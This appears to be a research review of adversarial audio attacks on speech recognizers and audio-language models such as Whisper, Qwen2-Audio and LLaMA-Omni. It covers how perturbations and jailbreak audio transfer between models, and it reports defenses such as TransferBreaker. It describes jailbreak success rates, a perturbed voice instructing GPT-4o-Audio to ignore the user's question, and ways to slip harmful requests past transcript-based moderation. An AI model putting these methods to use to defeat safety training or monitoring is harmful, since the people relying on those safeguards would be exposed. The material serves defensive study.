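An encoder copied from Whisper comes from a model that small perturbations can easily disrupt. Whisper was known for coping well with noise and unfamiliar recordings when Olivier and Raj attacked it in 2022. They compared it with a smaller SpeechBrain recognizer trained only on audiobooks. Under white noise as strong as the speech, the SpeechBrain model got 89.1% of words wrong and the multilingual Whisper small model got 52.0% wrong. Under computed perturbations at 35 decibels, their error rates were almost equal, at 75.9% and 75.4%. Whisper's much larger training set had helped against random perturbations but not against computed ones.

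Larger Whisper models were more robust. The same attack raised the word error rate from 5.8% to 103% for the smallest multilingual model and from 1.6% to 45.3% for the largest.

Olivier and Raj attacked each model with its own gradients, so these results don't show transfer between sizes. Later tests covered transfer from Whisper small to the other sizes. Olivier and Raj also made a universal perturbation, which carries over between recordings but not between models. They computed it on 70 sentences in seven languages to make Whisper medium identify every language as Serbian. At about 40 decibels, it raised the word error rate on new recordings by 20 to 40 percentage points.

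That attack exploits a feature that an audio-language model may not inherit. Multilingual Whisper first outputs a token for the language and then transcribes in that language, so a wrong first token can ruin the whole transcript. For Armenian and Lithuanian, perturbations computed for individual recordings pushed the error rate above 100% after only 30 optimization steps. An audio-language model that takes only Whisper's encoder has no language token and so lacks this weakness, but a Whisper recognizer running alongside it is still vulnerable.

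### From a public recognizer to private copies

Nafez and colleagues provide the closest measurement of transfer to retrained copies. Many organizations fine-tune a public recognizer for their own language and keep the new weights private. In the study, the attacker has the public model but never sees or queries the private copy beforehand. The attacker computes a separate perturbation for each recording, using 50 gradient steps that raise the loss on the correct transcript, and then plays the perturbed recording to the private copy.

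The four public models were Whisper medium, Whisper large-v3-turbo, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0, and MMS, a recognizer for more than 1,000 languages. The researchers fine-tuned each on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, and tested it on about four hours. At the 27-decibel limit, the perturbation had about one five-hundredth of the energy of the speech. The Polish recordings scored 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility. The researchers describe the change as a faint, steady hiss.

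The table gives the private copies' word error rates, in percent, on clean and then on perturbed speech.

| Copy of | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 9.6 → 86.7 | 12.5 → 83.6 | 24.7 → 110.0 |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 9.6 → 68.4 | 12.6 → 75.8 | 24.9 → 106.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 12.2 → 86.2 | 19.8 → 109.9 | 22.9 → 105.1 |
| MMS | 8.9 → 84.0 | 14.2 → 97.9 | 24.7 → 97.3 |

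The same attack raised the average error rate from 24.5% to about 136% on the public models themselves, and from 16.4% to 92.6% on the copies. Roughly two-thirds of the added errors therefore carried over to models whose weights the attacker had never seen. That fraction is only a rough guide, because rates above 100% partly reflect how much extra text a recognizer inserts. The copies' average character error rate rose from 4.3% to 48.3%.

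The hiss alone can't explain this. When Nafez and colleagues mixed the Polish recordings with a babble of voices at 15 decibels, the Whisper medium copy's error rate rose only from 9.6% to 12.9%, even though the babble had about 16 times the energy of the perturbation. The copies of wav2vec 2.0 and MMS had error rates of 22.6% and 15.6% with the babble. The study gives no error bars, but the differences are far too large for their absence to affect the main finding.

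More fine-tuning gave surprisingly little protection against the perturbations. The researchers trained Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech, testing the copies after 30 hours and then every 100 hours. Accuracy on clean speech improved steadily, but the error rate on perturbed speech fell by only four or five percentage points between 30 and 1,000 hours, to about 82%.

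Given this result, further training of a copied encoder is not enough reason to dismiss transfer. But the result covers only two models, each trained for a single pass on one kind of speech in one language, and both kept doing the same task. Kimi-Audio's encoder may have trained on 10,000 times as much audio while connected to a new language model. The curve stays nearly flat up to 1,000 hours, but we can't reliably extrapolate it to 10 million.

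The type of error depended on the recognizer's design. Whisper is an encoder-decoder recognizer, so each token depends partly on the tokens before it. When the encoder's output became unreliable, the decoder sometimes repeated itself or produced fluent text unrelated to the recording. In one example, Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching, an error that a reader could not detect from the transcript alone.

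The wav2vec 2.0 and MMS models are CTC recognizers, which score characters separately for each short frame of sound. Their errors stayed closer to the speech and were mostly wrong or missing characters and broken words, such as "zbiory byty obfite" turning into "z biory ble o bfte". This visible damage is easier to notice than Whisper's invented sentences, which look normal.

### Training a copy to resist

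The usual defense is adversarial fine-tuning, which adds perturbed recordings to the training data and trains the model to transcribe them correctly. In the standard version, the developer keeps computing new perturbations against the model as it changes. Nafez and colleagues found that this lowered the average error rate under attack from 92.6% to 42.8% but raised the rate on clean speech from 16.4% to 20.3%.

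They argue that the standard method prepares the copy for the wrong attacker. Someone who has only the public model will compute perturbations on that model, so the copy should train mainly on those. Their method, TransferBreaker, minimizes

$$L_{\text{clean}} + 4\,L_{\text{perturbed}} + 2.5\,D$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ and $L_{\text{perturbed}}$ are the private copy's transcription losses on the clean and perturbed versions of a recording. $D$ is the mean squared difference between the copy's encoder output for the perturbed recording and the public model's encoder output for the clean one. Minimizing $D$ moves the copy's output toward the public model's. The weights 4 and 2.5 are the researchers' defaults.

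At each training step, the method picks one of two kinds of perturbation at random, with equal probability. One kind is computed on the public model alone. The other combines the gradients of the public model and the copy, starting almost entirely with the public model's and ending with an equal mix. The mixed perturbations are meant to prepare the copy for an attacker who has trained a similar model.

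The average error rate under attack fell to 27.8%, and the rate on clean speech was 18.9%. Most of the improvement over the standard method came from using the public model's perturbations. For Whisper medium in Polish, 44.0% of words were wrong with the standard method and 22.4% after training on the public model's perturbations alone. The full method did slightly worse against this attack, at 24.2%, but better against an attacker with a similar model.

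To test that case, the researchers assumed an attacker who knows the whole defense and uses it to train a surrogate from the same public model. The table shows the percentage of words the defended Polish copies got wrong as the surrogate came closer to the target.

| Perturbation computed on | Whisper medium | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 24.2 | 24.8 |
| Surrogate trained on audiobooks | 44.1 | 40.7 |
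| Surrogate trained on the target's own data | 48.6 | 45.2 |
| The target itself | 57.5 | 54.5 |

The figures for the public model are low because the defense was trained specifically against perturbations made with that model. The other rows better show the effect of relatedness. Attacks made on a surrogate with the same starting weights and training method, but trained on different speech, caused errors at about three-quarters of the rate of a direct attack. When the surrogate was also trained on the same speech, the two models differed only in the randomness of training. The error rate rose but stayed about nine percentage points below that of a direct attack, so even nearly identical models don't share every weakness.

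Across all the Polish and Portuguese tests with surrogates trained on audiobooks, TransferBreaker averaged 43.1% and standard adversarial fine-tuning averaged 45.0%, so the new method is barely better than the old one against an attacker this well informed. A stronger attack that combined six versions of the surrogate added two or three points.

Cleaning or altering the sound before transcription is simpler but less effective. With a general noise remover, the ordinary copy of Whisper medium got 64.2% of words wrong on Polish speech under attack. A more elaborate method, which adds noise and then reconstructs the speech, lowered that to 51.8% but raised the error rate on clean speech to 23.1%. Olivier and Raj had earlier added random noise before transcription with Whisper's base model, which cut the error rate under attack from 90.3% to 35.6% but raised it on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%.

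TransferBreaker's main drawback is slow training, though it doesn't slow transcription afterwards. One pass through 30 hours of Polish took 5.2 hours for Whisper medium, compared with 25 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. Someone running a recognizer beside an audio-language model could adapt the method by computing the training perturbations on the audio-language model. If it worked, the transcript would stay closer to the spoken words, but the audio-language model would remain just as vulnerable.

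### From an audio-language model back to a recognizer

In the TransferBreaker experiments, researchers attacked one recognizer by raising its transcription loss, then counted transcription errors in another. The attack's goal was nearly the same as the damage they measured, which favors transfer. An attack on an audio-language model usually targets the model's reply rather than a transcript.

Each private Whisper copy in these experiments inherited the public model's decoder as well as its encoder, including the decoder's tendency to invent text when the encoder's output is unreliable. The attacker also computed the perturbation through that decoder. An attack on Qwen2-Audio can exploit weaknesses in the encoder it took from Whisper, but not those in Whisper's decoder, which Qwen2-Audio doesn't include. If most of the damage in the experiments came from the decoder, much less would carry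 over from Qwen2-Audio to a Whisper-based recognizer. Nafez and colleagues didn't measure the encoder's and decoder's contributions separately, for example by swapping decoders between the public model and its copy.

Their perturbations also went in the opposite direction, from the original model to its descendants, whereas one computed on Qwen2-Audio would have to go from a descendant back to the original. This may matter less, since the alignment between two models' gradients is the same whichever one the attacker uses. But the damage also depends on how sensitive the receiving model is, and the public models made more errors than their copies even on clean speech. Nobody in this study ran the reverse test, but others could, since Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Whisper large-v3 all have downloadable weights.

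Finally, all the attacks were untargeted. Nafez and colleagues point out that a recognizer guaranteed to keep the correct transcript would also be safe from targeted attacks, but they offer no such guarantee. A copy that gets 92.6% of words wrong might still never output the sentence an attacker chose. These results give good reason to expect that an untargeted perturbation of a Whisper-derived encoder will also cause errors in Whisper's transcript, but much less reason to expect the transcript to contain a hidden command.

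## Jailbreak audio given to another model

Nafez and colleagues showed that transcription errors carry over well between related recognizers. Jailbreaks carry over much less well from one audio-language model to another, even when both encoders are derived from Whisper. The effect of jailbreak audio on a standalone recognizer is harder to establish because few researchers have tested this, and those who did all used Whisper.

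### AdvWave-P on two models

AdvWave, a jailbreak from 2025, places an adversarial sound after the spoken request. Its developers reported success on more than 90% of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Jin and colleagues later made AdvWave-P, a version that adds a perturbation to the request itself. In an October 2026 audit, Chen and colleagues tested AdvWave-P on Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, two open models that answer spoken questions. A synthetic voice read 520 AdvBench requests, and both models received the same clean recordings.

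The perturbations raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 76.7% on Qwen2-Audio and from 41% to 61% on LLaMA-Omni. For 50 of the requests, the researchers then gave each model the unchanged recordings computed for the other. They report no transfer in either direction.

Qwen2-Audio's encoder comes from Whisper large-v3. For LLaMA-Omni's encoder, the audit gives only the input format, a spectrogram with 128 bands. Whisper large-v3 uses this format, unlike large-v2, so the encoders in Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni probably started from the same weights, though Qwen2-Audio's developers trained theirs further.

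If so, the result counts against the idea that a shared encoder is enough for a jailbreak to transfer. Even if a perturbation shifts the output of both encoders in the same way, LLaMA-Omni feeds that output to a different language model, which the attack wasn't designed to make comply. Ziv and colleagues' encoder-only attack doesn't have this problem, but nobody has tried it on this pair. A simpler possible explanation for the null result is that further training changed Qwen2-Audio's encoder so much that the perturbation shifts the two encoders' outputs differently.

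LLaMA-Omni is a poor model for this test because it complied with 41% of the requests before any attack, and even the perturbations computed on LLaMA-Omni itself added only 20 percentage points. If Qwen2-Audio's perturbations had half that effect, they would have added 10 points. The sampling error on a rate of 41% with 50 requests is about 14 points either way, so a moderate amount of transfer could easily have gone unnoticed.

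The test in the opposite direction, from LLaMA-Omni to Qwen2-Audio, is more informative because Qwen2-Audio refused almost every clean request. Even a few extra successes would have been noticeable. The perturbations made for LLaMA-Omni overcame about a third of that model's refusals. If they had worked as well on Qwen2-Audio, about 17 of the 50 requests would have succeeded. The null result rules out transfer at that rate, but not an effect of a few percent.

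### Eight sources and ten receivers

A different group, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), made a much larger comparison in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*. They computed jailbreaks on each of eight audio-language models and tested them on the other seven and on two further models. The carriers were 50 AdvBench requests in a synthetic voice. The perturbations had no amplitude limit, so they could be far louder than those in the AdvWave-P audit, where the limit was 0.01. Because some models vary their answers, they gave each recording to a model ten times. They left out requests that a model would have fulfilled without an attack.

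The table shows five of the ten receiving models. Each range covers all the models on which the researchers computed the jailbreaks.

| Model given the audio | Encoder | Successful tries | Requests that succeeded at least once | Requests counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Whisper large-v3 | 0–1.8% | 0–4.0% | 50 |
| SpeechGPT | HuBERT | 1.4–5.0% | 9.1–20.5% | 44 |
| Qwen-Audio | Whisper large-v2 | 2.5–22.5% | 12.5–62.5% | 8 |
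| LLaMA-Omni | Probably Whisper large-v3 | 10.7–28.6% | 10.7–28.6% | 28 |
| SALMONN | Whisper and BEATs | 10.0–36.7% | 33.3–100% | 3 |

The last column is inferred from the percentages. SALMONN's percentages, for example, are all multiples of one third, which suggests three requests. Its 100% is therefore probably three out of three, which is too small a sample to be reliable, and the rates for Qwen-Audio are hardly more reliable.

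In these results, jailbreaks did not transfer better between models with related encoders. Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio started from successive versions of Whisper, yet the jailbreaks computed on Qwen-Audio never worked on Qwen2-Audio in 500 tries. SpeechGPT has no Whisper encoder and uses HuBERT to turn sound into discrete tokens, but an average of 2.5% of tries succeeded on it, compared with 0.5% on Qwen2-Audio.

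LLaMA-Omni's jailbreaks never worked on Qwen2-Audio, which agrees with the audit of the same pair. Qwen2-Audio's jailbreaks succeeded on 4 of the 28 requests that LLaMA-Omni had refused, while jailbreaks from SALMONN and from another model, LLaSM, succeeded on 8 of the same 28. If a common origin in large-v3 helped, Qwen2-Audio's jailbreaks should have been among the more successful against LLaMA-Omni.

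How readily the receiving model complies appears to matter more. By the same arithmetic, five of the ten models fulfilled at least 22 of the 50 requests without an attack. Average success rates for transferred jailbreaks were between 12% and 37% on those five models, and between 0.5% and 15% on the other five, which fulfilled at most 11 requests without an attack. A model that only narrowly refuses a request may comply after almost any disturbance to the audio. The transfer results include no comparison with random noise of the same loudness, so it is unclear how much of the success depends on the adversarial pattern.

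*AUDIOJAILBREAK* suggests that Qwen2-Audio resists transferred jailbreaks because its developers trained it on private data. But the model isn't robust in general, since jailbreaks computed directly on it, from the same kind of carrier, succeeded in 83.6% of tries.

The researchers also tested the attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, whose weights are private. None of the transferred harmful requests succeeded. In a second kind of attack, the attacker waits until a user has asked an ordinary question, then plays a recorded voice telling the model to ignore the question and answer with a rude refusal. When the voice carried a perturbation computed on one of the eight open models, the attack worked at least once in ten tries for 13% to 34% of the questions, depending on the open model. In the paper's example, GPT-4o-Audio ignored the same voice when it had no perturbation.

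So a perturbation can have some effect on a model whose encoder the attacker knows nothing about. But in this case the voice speaks the unwanted instruction aloud, so a correct transcript would reveal the attack. The target reply was also a fixed sentence that safety training rarely covers, which is much easier to get than instructions for a crime.

### How closely a jailbreak fits its model

A perturbation must keep most of its structure to work, even on the model it was made for. In the AdvWave-P audit, Chen and colleagues divided each perturbation into eight frequency bands and removed one band at a time, leaving the speech untouched. Success on Qwen2-Audio fell from 76.7% to between 5% and 29%, whichever band they removed. Removing the top band, from about 5.6 to 8 kilohertz, reduced success the most, but that band also held the most energy.

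Turning the whole perturbation down by the same amount of energy barely changed the success rate, which stayed between 75% and 79%. This suggests the attack depends more on the perturbation's pattern than on its loudness. But the comparison isn't quite even, because removing a band changes the perturbation four to seven times as much as turning it down does, and a different automatic judge scored the quieter versions.

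Some perturbations stopped working after they were saved and loaded again. With amplitude limits of 0.005 and 0.02 instead of 0.01, the attack succeeded on 84% and 76% of 50 requests while the researchers were computing it. When they restarted the model and gave it the finished recordings, the rates fell to 32% and 40%. They didn't find the cause. Since the attack can lose half its success on the same weights, it is unsurprising that it transfers weakly to other weights.

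In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) computed four seconds of noise that made Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen", and optimized it to survive shifts in time, added noise and missing frequencies. The finished attack still worked every time after they changed the sampling rate by 20%, but never after a 40% change. Compressing the sound with EnCodec, a neural network that encodes audio at low data rates, stopped it completely at every setting except the highest quality, where it worked half the time.

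The jailbreaks in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* were more robust. They survived AAC compression and moderate noise on several models, although MP3 compression and resampling to 8,000 samples a second weakened them more on the Qwen models. These results are relevant to transfer because a second encoder also keeps some details of a sound and discards others. An attacker who wanted a jailbreak to work on several models would have to account for that variation when computing the perturbation. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* proposes attacking several models at once as future work, but its transfer tests used perturbations computed on a single model.

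### Studies that stayed with one model at a time

Other recent attack papers don't test transfer between models, although some included the models needed to do so. Several also use "transferability" to mean something else.

In their section on transferability, Sadasivan and colleagues changed only the system instruction given to Qwen2-Audio. They told the model to ignore background noise, and the attack on "Hey Qwen" still worked every time. This matters to anyone who hopes to stop such attacks with a better prompt, but the test used the same encoder and language model throughout.

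Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, worked with Qwen2-Audio and IBM's Granite-Speech, which would have made a good comparison. Granite-Speech's encoder consists of ten Conformer blocks, which combine attention with convolution. For each model, they computed a sound meant to make it output nothing when placed before any speech. With a 3.2-second sound and the simplest decoding, Qwen2-Audio returned empty output for 100% of the test recordings and Granite-Speech for 98.5%.

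The researchers then tested the sound made for Qwen2-Audio on the same model with other recordings, languages and tasks. The sound was trained to stop the model from transcribing English audiobooks, but it also silenced 97% of answers when the prompt asked for the speaker's gender. On German speech it silenced only 74% of transcripts. The researchers didn't play either model's sound to the other model, so they didn't test transfer between an encoder descended from Whisper and one of a different design.

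Their results show that an attack with the same aim can need a different sound when a different model processes the Whisper encoder's output. Raina and colleagues silenced Whisper with 0.64-second sounds. Sounds of that length computed on Qwen2-Audio silenced none of its transcripts, although they raised the word error rate from 6.6% to 22.1%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2-Audio's size, which is about nine times that of Whisper medium. Raina and colleagues' sounds also acted on Whisper's decoder, which Qwen2-Audio doesn't have.

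In *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026) attacked Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n. The first three have encoders that started from Whisper. The researchers tested each attack only on the model they computed it on, so the results can't show whether the three related encoders share weaknesses.

Their main finding was that attacking the sound and the text prompt together succeeded 1.5 to 20 times as often as attacking only one of them. They computed a perturbation for the sound jointly with a string of nonsense tokens for the prompt. Perturbing only the sound was consistently weaker than changing only the text. A recognizer running beside the model receives the sound but not the text, so it gets only part of a joint attack.

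Krishnan and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which they combined hand-written jailbreak prompts with silence or random noise. This worked well on Qwen2-Audio, particularly when the noise was long, but the added sounds had no effect on Google's Gemini. The sounds weren't computed perturbations, but the failure on Gemini is another sign that Qwen2-Audio's responses to unusual sound are a poor guide to how other models respond.

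### What Whisper wrote

*AUDIOJAILBREAK* has the most systematic test of a standalone recognizer on jailbreak audio. The researchers transcribed the audio with Whisper large-v3 and gave the transcripts to OpenAI's moderation service, which rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. They report these ratings rather than word error rates because they were testing whether a transcript filter would detect the attack.

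When the carrier was a harmful request, the transcripts scored above 0.7. The researchers also ran Peri and colleagues' attack from *SpeechGuard*, which scored 0.75. Whisper must have transcribed enough of the harmful words for the service to detect them. In a separate listening test with 30 people, listeners judged that SpeechGuard's audio contained harmful instructions 79% of the time, so people could still hear the words too.

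This is fairly good evidence that a jailbreak perturbation needn't destroy a Whisper transcript. It doesn't show that the transcript was accurate, since a sentence can lose several words and still look toxic. The attack also doesn't need to hide the request, which is harmful from the start, because the perturbation is meant to prevent a refusal. A transcript of an AdvWave-P recording would also show the harmful request if the recognizer wrote down the spoken words.

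The toxicity scores fell close to zero when the researchers used harmless carriers, such as the question "Which is the largest planet?", ordinary sound effects, and music without lyrics. Whisper evidently didn't write down the harmful content that the audio-language model produced. But a near-zero score could come from a correct transcript, harmless gibberish, or an empty transcript.

When Gupta and colleagues set no amplitude limit on jailbreaks for SALMONN, they found hostile sentences in Whisper's transcripts of the audio. The attacks in *AUDIOJAILBREAK* had no limit either, but the scores showed no comparable effect. The difference may be due to the targets. Gupta and colleagues targeted insults, whereas *AUDIOJAILBREAK* targeted openings such as "Sure, here is a tutorial", which have no obvious spoken counterpart. Average scores could also hide a few hostile transcripts.

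Speeding up the recording also hid the request. In the scenario where the attacker interrupts a user, playing the sound at three times normal speed instead of twice lowered the score from 0.35 to 0.02, while the attack on the audio-language model still worked every time. The recognizer probably failed because the speech was too fast. This is a weakness of transcripts, but it differs from transfer, because speeding up the recording would have the same effect on Whisper even if the attacker computed no perturbation.

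The only word error rate from a standalone recognizer in *AUDIOJAILBREAK* is Whisper large-v3's 49% on a set of synthesized jailbreaks. This figure doesn't measure the effect of adversarial perturbation, because the recordings had none. They contained nonsense strings that an attack on text models had produced and a synthetic voice had read aloud. Many of the strings weren't real words, so no recognizer could be expected to spell them correctly.

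Sadasivan and colleagues give word error rates for perturbed audio, but the transcripts come from Qwen2-Audio itself. They used 100 four-second audiobook clips to compute a single noise meant to push the encoder's output as far as possible from normal. They then added it to 2,000 other clips and had the model transcribe them. With a maximum amplitude of 0.1, the word error rate was 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar strength. At 0.01, the rates were 28% and 21%.

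Errors were counted against the model's own transcript of the clean clip, and some are only differences in wording. In one example, the model output "Transcript: 'Lectures.'" for the clean clip and just "Lectures." with random noise. This helps to explain why random noise produced so many errors, and why the error rate was the same at both amplitudes. The results also varied greatly between clips. Still, the louder perturbation clearly caused real transcription errors. "Colonel Kenton writes wisely" became a sentence about an eternal champion and a terrible member of parliament, which is fluent but wrong, like the text Whisper produces when its encoder fails.

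This attack used only the encoder, which descends from Whisper large-v3, so Whisper large-v3 would be the obvious recognizer to try next. The study didn't include it.

Three studies, including those by Gupta and colleagues and by Hussain and colleagues, have run adversarial audio made for a larger model through a standalone speech recognizer.

| Study | Attacked model | Recognizer | Relation of the encoders | Result reported |
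|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | SALMONN | Whisper | Related to one of SALMONN's two encoders | Example transcripts |
| Hussain and colleagues | VideoLLaMA2 | Whisper large-v2 | Not chosen for a shared encoder | Word error rate |
| *AUDIOJAILBREAK* | Not named for this test | Whisper large-v3 | Depends on the attacked model | Toxicity of the transcript |

No published study appears to compare a related and an unrelated recognizer on the same jailbreak audio. Without that comparison, a garbled transcript from Whisper could be caused by the shared encoder, a general weakness of speech recognizers, or the noise itself. Noise is a serious possibility for louder attacks. The perturbed recordings in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* scored only about 0.70 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility, although listeners recognized the words every time. A proper comparison would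 therefore need both a second recognizer and random noise of the same strength as the perturbation.

The whole AdvWave-P audit took less than 100 hours on a single type of data-center graphics processor, so computing time isn't the obstacle. The researchers are withholding the finished recordings for safety reasons but promise to release the code and settings, which another group could use to recompute the perturbations and run both recognizers on them.

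### Jailbreaks that spare the words

An attacker can also try to keep the transcript correct. Wang and colleagues' GRM partly did this, but it alters spectrograms rather than playable sound. In the AdvWave-P audit, Chen and colleagues applied GRM's rule for choosing frequencies to ordinary waveforms. They recomputed AdvWave-P perturbations for 20 requests using only the selected frequencies, about half the spectrum. These perturbations jailbroke Qwen2-Audio on 15 of the 20 requests (75%). Perturbations restricted to randomly chosen frequencies with the same total bandwidth succeeded 86% of the time on average, with individual draws between 75% and 95%. The attack therefore still worked as playable sound when restricted to GRM's frequencies, but they gave no advantage over random ones. Chen and colleagues didn't transcribe the resulting audio, so it isn't known whether the restriction kept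 the transcript correct.

Ma and colleagues computed a 3.2-second sound to make Qwen2-Audio transcribe English speech when its prompt asked for a French translation. When they placed the sound before the speech, the output was nearly always English. Its word error rate was 6.3%, slightly above the 5.2% measured without the sound when the prompt asked for a transcript. The sound also overrode a request for a Chinese translation, which the researchers hadn't used in computing it.

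This example shows that a perturbation can change what the language model does with speech while the encoder's output still carries nearly every word. A Whisper recognizer given the same file would receive three seconds of noise and then clear speech, and would probably transcribe the speech correctly unless the noise also affected its decoder. However, the attacker wanted an accurate transcript, so the low error rate was part of the objective, and the sound ended before the speech began. A jailbreak spread across the whole recording would be more likely to obscure the words.

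## Why errors transfer more easily than chosen words

Errors transfer more easily because any wrong transcript counts as an error, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the second recognizer writes the chosen phrase, such as "open the door". Perturbations often cause errors without producing the chosen words. The main exceptions occur when the recognizers were trained in similar ways or when the perturbation contains something close to real speech.

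### One sentence among many

In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) propose that attacks transfer less well the more precise they are, meaning the narrower their target. A targeted attack on CIFAR10, a standard image test, aims at one of ten labels. An attack on a speech recognizer with a vocabulary of 170,000 English words has $170{,}000^5$, or about $10^{26}$, possible five-word targets.

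A perturbation with only a weak effect on a second recognizer is much more likely to cause an error than to produce the attacker's chosen words. Suppose each word of a five-word sentence has a 30% chance of changing the way the attacker wants, independently of the others. An attacker who wants any error then succeeds with probability $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, while one who wants five particular words succeeds with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. Real recognizers use context, so the words aren't independent. But using 30% in both cases favors the targeted attack, because a recognizer is much less likely to output a particular wrong word than some wrong word.

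Partial agreement between two models' gradients may therefore be enough to cause errors in the second model's transcript. Making that model output a chosen sentence is harder, because each token in the sentence has to become more probable than every alternative.

Olivier and colleagues tested the idea on images with attacks that aimed for a ranking of labels, such as "car" first, "bird" second and "frog" third, instead of one wrong label. The attacks still succeeded more than 95% of the time on the classifier they were computed for. On another classifier, success fell from above 30% with one label to about 10% with longer rankings, which the researchers give as the rate for a random model.

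In one study, researchers tried a target easier than a whole phrase. They trained five small speech recognizers and computed perturbations meant only to add the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript. On average, 18% of these perturbations made another of the five recognizers begin its transcript with "But". An earlier study found that none transferred when the target was a whole phrase, but it used a different type of recognizer, so the easier target may not explain the entire difference.

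### Identical training, no transfer

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner listed as an open question whether one perturbation could make several recognizers output the same phrase. In *SoK* (2020), a survey with its own experiments, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues tested this under conditions that should have favored the attacker. They trained several copies of the recognizer DeepSpeech with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. They took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and perturbed them to make one copy output a phrase such as "open the door" or "delete my messages".

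Carlini and Wagner's method produced 17,243 successful recordings for 11 phrases. None of them made another copy output the phrase or even include it among its ten most probable transcripts. None of the 239,968 recordings made with projected gradient descent transferred either. The attacks also failed to transfer between copies trained from the same seed. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to small, unpredictable differences in how graphics processors carry out the training calculations, which give each copy different weaknesses.

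They also tried the easiest targets they could think of, which were the attacked recognizer's own second or third most probable transcript of each recording. If the correct transcript was "Mary had a little lamb", the second might be "Mary belittled a lamb". With faint perturbations, the second most probable transcript transferred in 6.5% of cases and the third in 3.0%. With stronger ones, the rates were 40% and 31%.

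Even a small, plausible change to the sentence usually failed to transfer when the perturbation was faint. Stronger perturbations transferred better, according to the researchers, because they pushed the recording further past the point where the attacked model changes its output. This leaves some margin if the second model changes its output at a slightly different point.

These experiments counted only how often the target text appeared, so the other copies may have made many transcription errors even when the count was zero. DeepSpeech is also an old design that uses a recurrent network, which processes sound one step at a time. In a follow-up, *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues looked for the causes of the failure and named six factors that affect targeted transfer: the type of input, the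 use of a traditional compressed form of the spectrum, recurrent networks, the type of output, the size of the vocabulary, and the size of the output sequence. The last two fit the argument about target precision, but the others concern the recognizer's design.

Abdullah and colleagues' survey mentions one earlier success, an attack called CommanderSong that hides spoken commands in music. It transferred from the open recognizer Kaldi to a service from the Chinese company iFlytek, but not to DeepSpeech. The survey suggests that iFlytek was using a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model. If so, this was an early case of an attack transferring because one model was derived from the other.

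### Stronger perturbations

In a second survey with the short title *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) disagree with the first. They argue that the robustness of the adversarial pattern may matter more than how similar the two models are. In their view, the earlier perturbations failed because they fitted one copy of DeepSpeech too closely.

To test this, they attacked DeepSpeech 0.1.0 with the same basic method, but added noise during the calculation and limited the perturbation to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 hertz, where most speech energy lies. They applied the perturbations to two-second clips of songs. Five of the ten target phrases transferred to Microsoft's speech service, and some also transferred to later versions of DeepSpeech.

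The pattern of successes supports their doubts about model similarity. "Turn off the light" never worked on DeepSpeech 0.2.0 or 0.3.0, but 87 of its 92 recordings worked on Microsoft's service. Of the 141 recordings for "Where is my car", 140 worked on each of those DeepSpeech versions and 120 worked on Microsoft's service. The recordings for a phrase are close variants of one another, because the researchers saved a new one after every ten steps of a single optimization run. Five phrases out of ten is therefore a better summary of the results than these large fractions.

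The signal-to-noise ratios were only about 4 to 12 decibels, so the song had about 2.5 to 16 times the energy of the perturbation. Chen and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten most probable transcripts or Microsoft's top five. This lenient count can't fully explain the disagreement, because Abdullah and colleagues found no target phrases in their top ten either. The strength of the perturbations probably explains more of it, since stronger perturbations also transferred better in the first survey's easier test.

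Speech-like timing may have made these perturbations robust. An attack can make DeepSpeech write "weather" from a sound lasting only 120 milliseconds, too short for a person to say the word. In the two-second clips, the parts of each word were spaced more like normal speech, and these clips gave better results than others. A sound with the timing of real speech should be more likely to work on other recognizers, because all of them learned from real speech.

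### The same pairs under both kinds of attack

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran untargeted and targeted attacks between the same pairs of recognizers, which allows a more direct comparison than setting one study's errors against another's chosen phrases. The table gives word error rates. A high rate in the third column means the second recognizer got the spoken words wrong, and a low rate in the last column means its transcript was close to the attacker's sentence.

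| Perturbation computed on | Recognizer tested | Untargeted: errors against the spoken words | Targeted: errors against the chosen sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent encoder with CTC output | Same encoder with a decoder | 121% | 85.8% |
| Transformer encoder with CTC output | Recurrent encoder with a decoder | 14.1% | 95.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, fine-tuned on 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, fine-tuned on 100 hours | 80.0% | 48.2% |
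| wav2vec 2.0 base, fine-tuned on 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, fine-tuned on 960 hours | 84.4% | 61.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, fine-tuned on 960 hours | 37.5% | 62.7% |

The first row is especially relevant to an audio-language model and a recognizer that share an encoder, because it covers two different output stages that use the same encoder. An untargeted perturbation computed through one stage ruined the transcript from the other. A targeted perturbation made the first stage output the chosen sentence with a 4.6% error rate, but the second stage's output remained far from that sentence. Sharing an encoder was therefore enough to transfer errors but not a chosen sentence, even though both stages had the same task.

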